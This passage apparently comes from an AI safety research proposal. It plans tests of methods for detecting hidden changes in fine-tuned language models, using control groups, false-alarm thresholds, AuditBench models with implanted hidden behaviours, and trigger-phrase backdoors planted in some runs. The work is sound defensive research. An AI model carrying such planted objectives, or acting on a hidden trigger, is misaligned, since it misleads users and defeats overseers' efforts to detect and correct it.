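Before anyone relies on these distances, researchers should test them on runs where they know what changed. They could start 60 runs from the same checkpoint, 20 in each of three groups. The first group would train on data that teach the model a new objective, such as recommending one company's products. The second would train on correct solutions to maths problems to improve the model's skill, and the third would continue with the original training data. Only the first group should trigger an alarm. Since all the runs share a starting point, researchers could use one set of continuations for all 60, and scoring them would take about 213 hours.

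The planted objective should vary in strength. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this by changing only the share of harmful answers, while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed. With reasoning off, its Qwen model declined unneeded resources 5 points less often at a 25% share, 15 points less at 50% and 43 points less at 100%. A series like this shows how large the drift must be before a method can detect it, which a single strong example can't show.

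The researchers must also confirm that the planting worked, because otherwise a method could appear to miss a change that never happened. The 56 language models in *AuditBench* (2026), which have implanted hidden behaviours, could serve for a cheaper first test using only finished models. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, and only seven showed the behaviour both in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

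The skill runs need checking as well, because training on harmless data can have side effects. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, training on correct medical advice shifted the models' internal trait readings by more than the further shift that harmful content produced. Models trained on the correct advice also refused fewer harmful requests in some settings. A run with such a side effect doesn't belong in the skill group.

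The skill runs should also move the model as far as the planted runs do, measured by KL divergence. Otherwise, a method could succeed just by detecting large changes. Nghiem and colleagues found that an alarm based only on the size of drift along their main trait axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints from long, harmless runs.

Each method would get its threshold from the separate set of 19 harmless runs, so that all methods have the same expected false alarm rate. The comparison should count runs, not checkpoints, because the 20 checkpoints of one run are closely related. Even if none of 20 skill runs raised a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

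The main risk is that the reward distance will raise false alarms in the skill group, because learning to get the right answer can look like a near-reversal of preferences, as the earlier multiplication example showed. The researchers could therefore compute the distance twice, once on states where the model has to solve something and once on choices that need no new skill. If the distance raises alarms in the skill group on both sets of states, it is measuring competence. To be worth using, it should detect more planted changes than KL divergence and the smaller behavioural probe do at the same false alarm rate.

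In half of the planted runs, the model could be trained to follow the new objective only when a prompt contains a rare phrase that appears in none of the 200 prompts. Adding the phrase to a few prompts at a time would then show what fraction of them must contain it before each method detects the change.
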